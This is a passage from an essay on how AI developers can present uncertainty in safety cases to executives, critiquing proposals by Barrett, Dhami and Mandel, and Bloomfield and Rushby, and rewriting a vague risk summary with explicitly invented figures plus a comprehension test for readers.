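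In one example with hypothetical figures, a developer has 17% confidence in a claim about novel cyberattacks. One doubt is that such attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the system online might not shut it down in an emergency. Disproving the first doubt would raise confidence to 25%, and disproving the second would raise it to 20%. An executive can learn from this that the first doubt matters more without accepting the 17%, although that ranking also depends on the figures the team started with.

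A team that can't defend "1 in 1,000" can't defend "very low" either if that is roughly what it means by the phrase, and the phrase makes its guess harder to challenge. A team that has no estimate should say so. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and do not know.

Between those cases, a team may be able to give a range but not a single figure. Dhami and Mandel generally recommend precise numbers, but accept that a range may be best when a problem involves many uncertainties. However, readers interpret ranges differently. Some think every value is equally likely, and others think the middle is most likely. Some take the upper end to be the correct value, while others base their decision on the lower end. In one study, nearly half of the participants given a range waited for more information,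 even though they had a best estimate and waiting was costly. A range is easier to use if the writer states the best estimate and explains what the two ends represent.

A single number can be ambiguous too, because readers may take it to mean "about", "at least" or "at most". A developer whose safeguard never failed in 300 test runs might report a failure rate of 1%, meaning that the rate is probably no higher. Another might report 1% as its best estimate. A cautious reader might take either figure as a minimum, as some people did when they read how far an aircraft could fly without refuelling. Adding "about" or "no more than" would make the meaning clear.

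### Diagrams, curves and a sentencing statement

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers present confidence to executives visually, with words and numbers to clarify the picture. They mainly propose a diagram showing how a safety case rates on four scales: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and confidence expressed as a number. High agreement would mean that assessors with different incentives, including a regulator or its representatives, had reviewed the case thoroughly. In their example for the cyber case, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect to prompt questions from the decision-maker.

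The diagram would help executives see why confidence is low. But all four scales describe confidence in the case, not the probability of harm. An executive who saw high ratings for evidence, argument and agreement could easily assume that the risk was low, even if the developer had excellent evidence of a substantial risk. Ratings such as "high" need definitions, just as "very low" does, and the diagram will reflect any bias in the people who fill it in.

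Barrett and colleagues propose showing harm as a curve of possible losses. The area under the curve to the right of, say, $1 billion is the chance of losing more than that. They think this is more informative than "a 10% risk of X" because readers can see the whole spread of outcomes. They concede that their own analysis of the cyber case could not have produced such a curve.

Even with good data, a curve like this would be a poor way to show very small risks. If the area under it filled a sheet of A4 paper, a 1 in 10,000 chance would take up about 6 square millimetres. A short list would be easier to read. With invented figures, it might give a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than $10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than $1 billion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing more than $100 billion.

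The evidence for preferring pictures is weak. Barrett and colleagues claim that visual information works best, but they cite a 2009 article that proposes a framework for visualising risk. They support the curve by citing *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), an article about intelligence analysis, and mention that people find such pictures more desirable than words or numbers, though people may like a curve and still misread it. Dhami and Mandel list as an open question whether graphs help readers understand ranges. The most relevant result may be that climate negotiators moved closer to a forecast when they could see each model's estimate. A developer could try something similar by plotting each assessor's estimate as a dot. Barrett and colleagues call for randomised trials of visuals for safety cases, but report none of their own.

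Two of their other proposals use words and numbers. One would define "unacceptable" with a template: a probability greater than X% of losing more than $Y billion, or more than Z lives per million. This would make the top-level claim much less vague, but the template doesn't specify a time period.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a sentencing statement, written in the first person, in which the evaluator declares, among other things, that they understand the system and have actively explored doubts, and describes what evidence could disprove the claim. This gives the executive a particular person to question, but an evaluator could sign most of these declarations without much thought. An executive learns little from "I have actively explored doubts" unless the evaluator lists the doubts and what came of them.

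### "10% will" or "90% will not"

A 10% chance of harm is also a 90% chance of no harm, and people respond differently to the two descriptions. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to state the chance of harm, because stating the chance of no harm may encourage risk-taking. They cite medical research in which patients were more willing to take a drug when they heard it had a 90% chance of no side effects.

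A developer that chooses a description for its effect on the reader is steering a decision the reader should make, even if it steers towards caution. Too much caution can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful system. The developer can instead give both figures: "Of every 100 attacks, the safeguards miss about 10 and stop about 90." Barrett and colleagues do not discuss this option, but it makes either figure harder to overlook.

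Giving both the chance of harm and the chance of safety works less well for very small risks. A 99.9% and a 99.99% chance of safety look almost the same, but the corresponding chances of harm, 10 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, are obviously different. A summary about catastrophes should therefore lead with the chance of harm, even if that changes how cautious readers are.

### Rewriting the sentence

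The invented summary from the start was "We are firmly convinced that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." The table replaces it one step at a time. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the new summary. All its figures and test results are invented.

| What the step adds | New wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | "Someone could use the system to attack critical infrastructure and cause more than $1 billion in losses that would not otherwise have happened." |
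| Period | "We assessed the chance of this in the 12 months after release." |
| Range | "Seven assessors, three of them from outside the company, made separate estimates. The lowest was 1 in 10,000, the middle one was 5 in 10,000 and the highest was 20 in 10,000." |
| Meaning of "unacceptable" | "The company will not accept a chance above 10 in 10,000. Two of the seven assessors think the chance is higher than that." |
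| Strength of evidence | "In our tests, the system solved 4 of 40 hacking exercises. Outside testers repeated 20 of the exercises and got the same results." |
| Main doubt | "Skilled attackers may get more out of the system than our testers did." |
| What would change the judgement | "We will withdraw this assessment if anyone gets the system to solve more than 10 of the 40 exercises using publicly available tools." |

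The new version shows a disagreement that was not visible in the original. Five of the seven assessors think the risk is acceptable by the company's own standard, but two do not. The company could have called itself "firmly convinced" based on the five alone. An executive can now ask the two dissenters for their reasons and decide whether a majority is good enough.

The ends of the range are the lowest and highest of seven actual estimates, so its meaning is clear and doesn't depend on anyone claiming to know the true probability. Readers can compare the estimates without arithmetic because they all use the same denominator. The evidence step gives test results instead of a grade such as "moderate", which would need its own definition. The last step covers "responsiveness to new information", one of the three components of confidence in *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017).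 It also gives outsiders a way to prove the company wrong.

If the assessors could not agree on even a rough range, the third step might read: "We cannot estimate this chance, because we do not know how well the exercises predict success against real infrastructure." The executive would know that she was deciding without an estimate, and she would still learn from the other steps what harm to consider and what the tests had found.

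The new summary is about ten times as long as the original, and some executives will complain, but it fits easily on one page. A reader who insists on a single sentence could be given this one: "Five of seven assessors think the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack in the first year is within our limit of 10 in 10,000, and two think it is higher."

### A test before release

The writer of a summary is badly placed to judge whether it is clear, so a developer or regulator should test it on other people first. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the summary's designers stay out of the testing, and think readers should be able to understand the summary without extra materials. Barrett and colleagues don't give a sample size or pass mark.

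The participants should resemble the people who will make the decision, such as board members and senior officials who have no technical training and have not worked on the case. Students are a poor substitute because they may respond differently to the format, as they did in the climate study. Busy officials are hard to recruit, but Friedman and colleagues recruited them through two military education programmes, which gave the survey to whole blocks of the people enrolled. More than 95% responded. To keep an unreleased model confidential, the test could describe a fictional system in the same format.

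The organisers would randomly assign 120 participants to three groups of 40. The first would read the new summary. The second would read the same text with a diagram, as a first test of whether pictures help, although groups this small would reveal only a large difference. The third would read a version in which every estimate was 100 times as high and all seven assessors thought the risk exceeded the limit. If the third group were as willing as the first to approve the system, the numbers would not be affecting decisions.

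After a few minutes, the organisers would take the summary away so that nobody could copy the answers, then ask questions such as these. The answers in brackets are for the first two groups.

- Would an attack that caused $50 million in losses count towards the stated chance? (No.)
- What period do the estimates cover? (The 12 months after release.)
- According to the most worried assessor, how many releases like this one out of 10,000 would lead to such an attack? (20.)
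- Did every assessor think the risk was within the company's limit? (No, two did not.)
- Do the tests show that the system cannot help a skilled attacker? (No.)
- What result would make the company withdraw its assessment? (The system solving more than 10 of the 40 exercises.)

A participant would pass by answering all six questions correctly, and a version of the summary would pass if at least 37 of its 40 readers did. A summary that only 80% of such readers could understand would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one that 95% could understand would have about an 86% chance. Answering all six questions correctly is demanding, because someone with a 97% chance of getting each one right has only about an 83% chance of getting them all right, if the questions are independent. The organisers might decide that some questions are not essential, but they should do so before they see any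 answers. If a version fails, the writers can revise the part that people misunderstood and test it again on new readers.

The organisers should also ask whether each participant would approve the system, but they should not mark the answer right or wrong, because two people can fully understand the same summary and still disagree about how much risk to accept.
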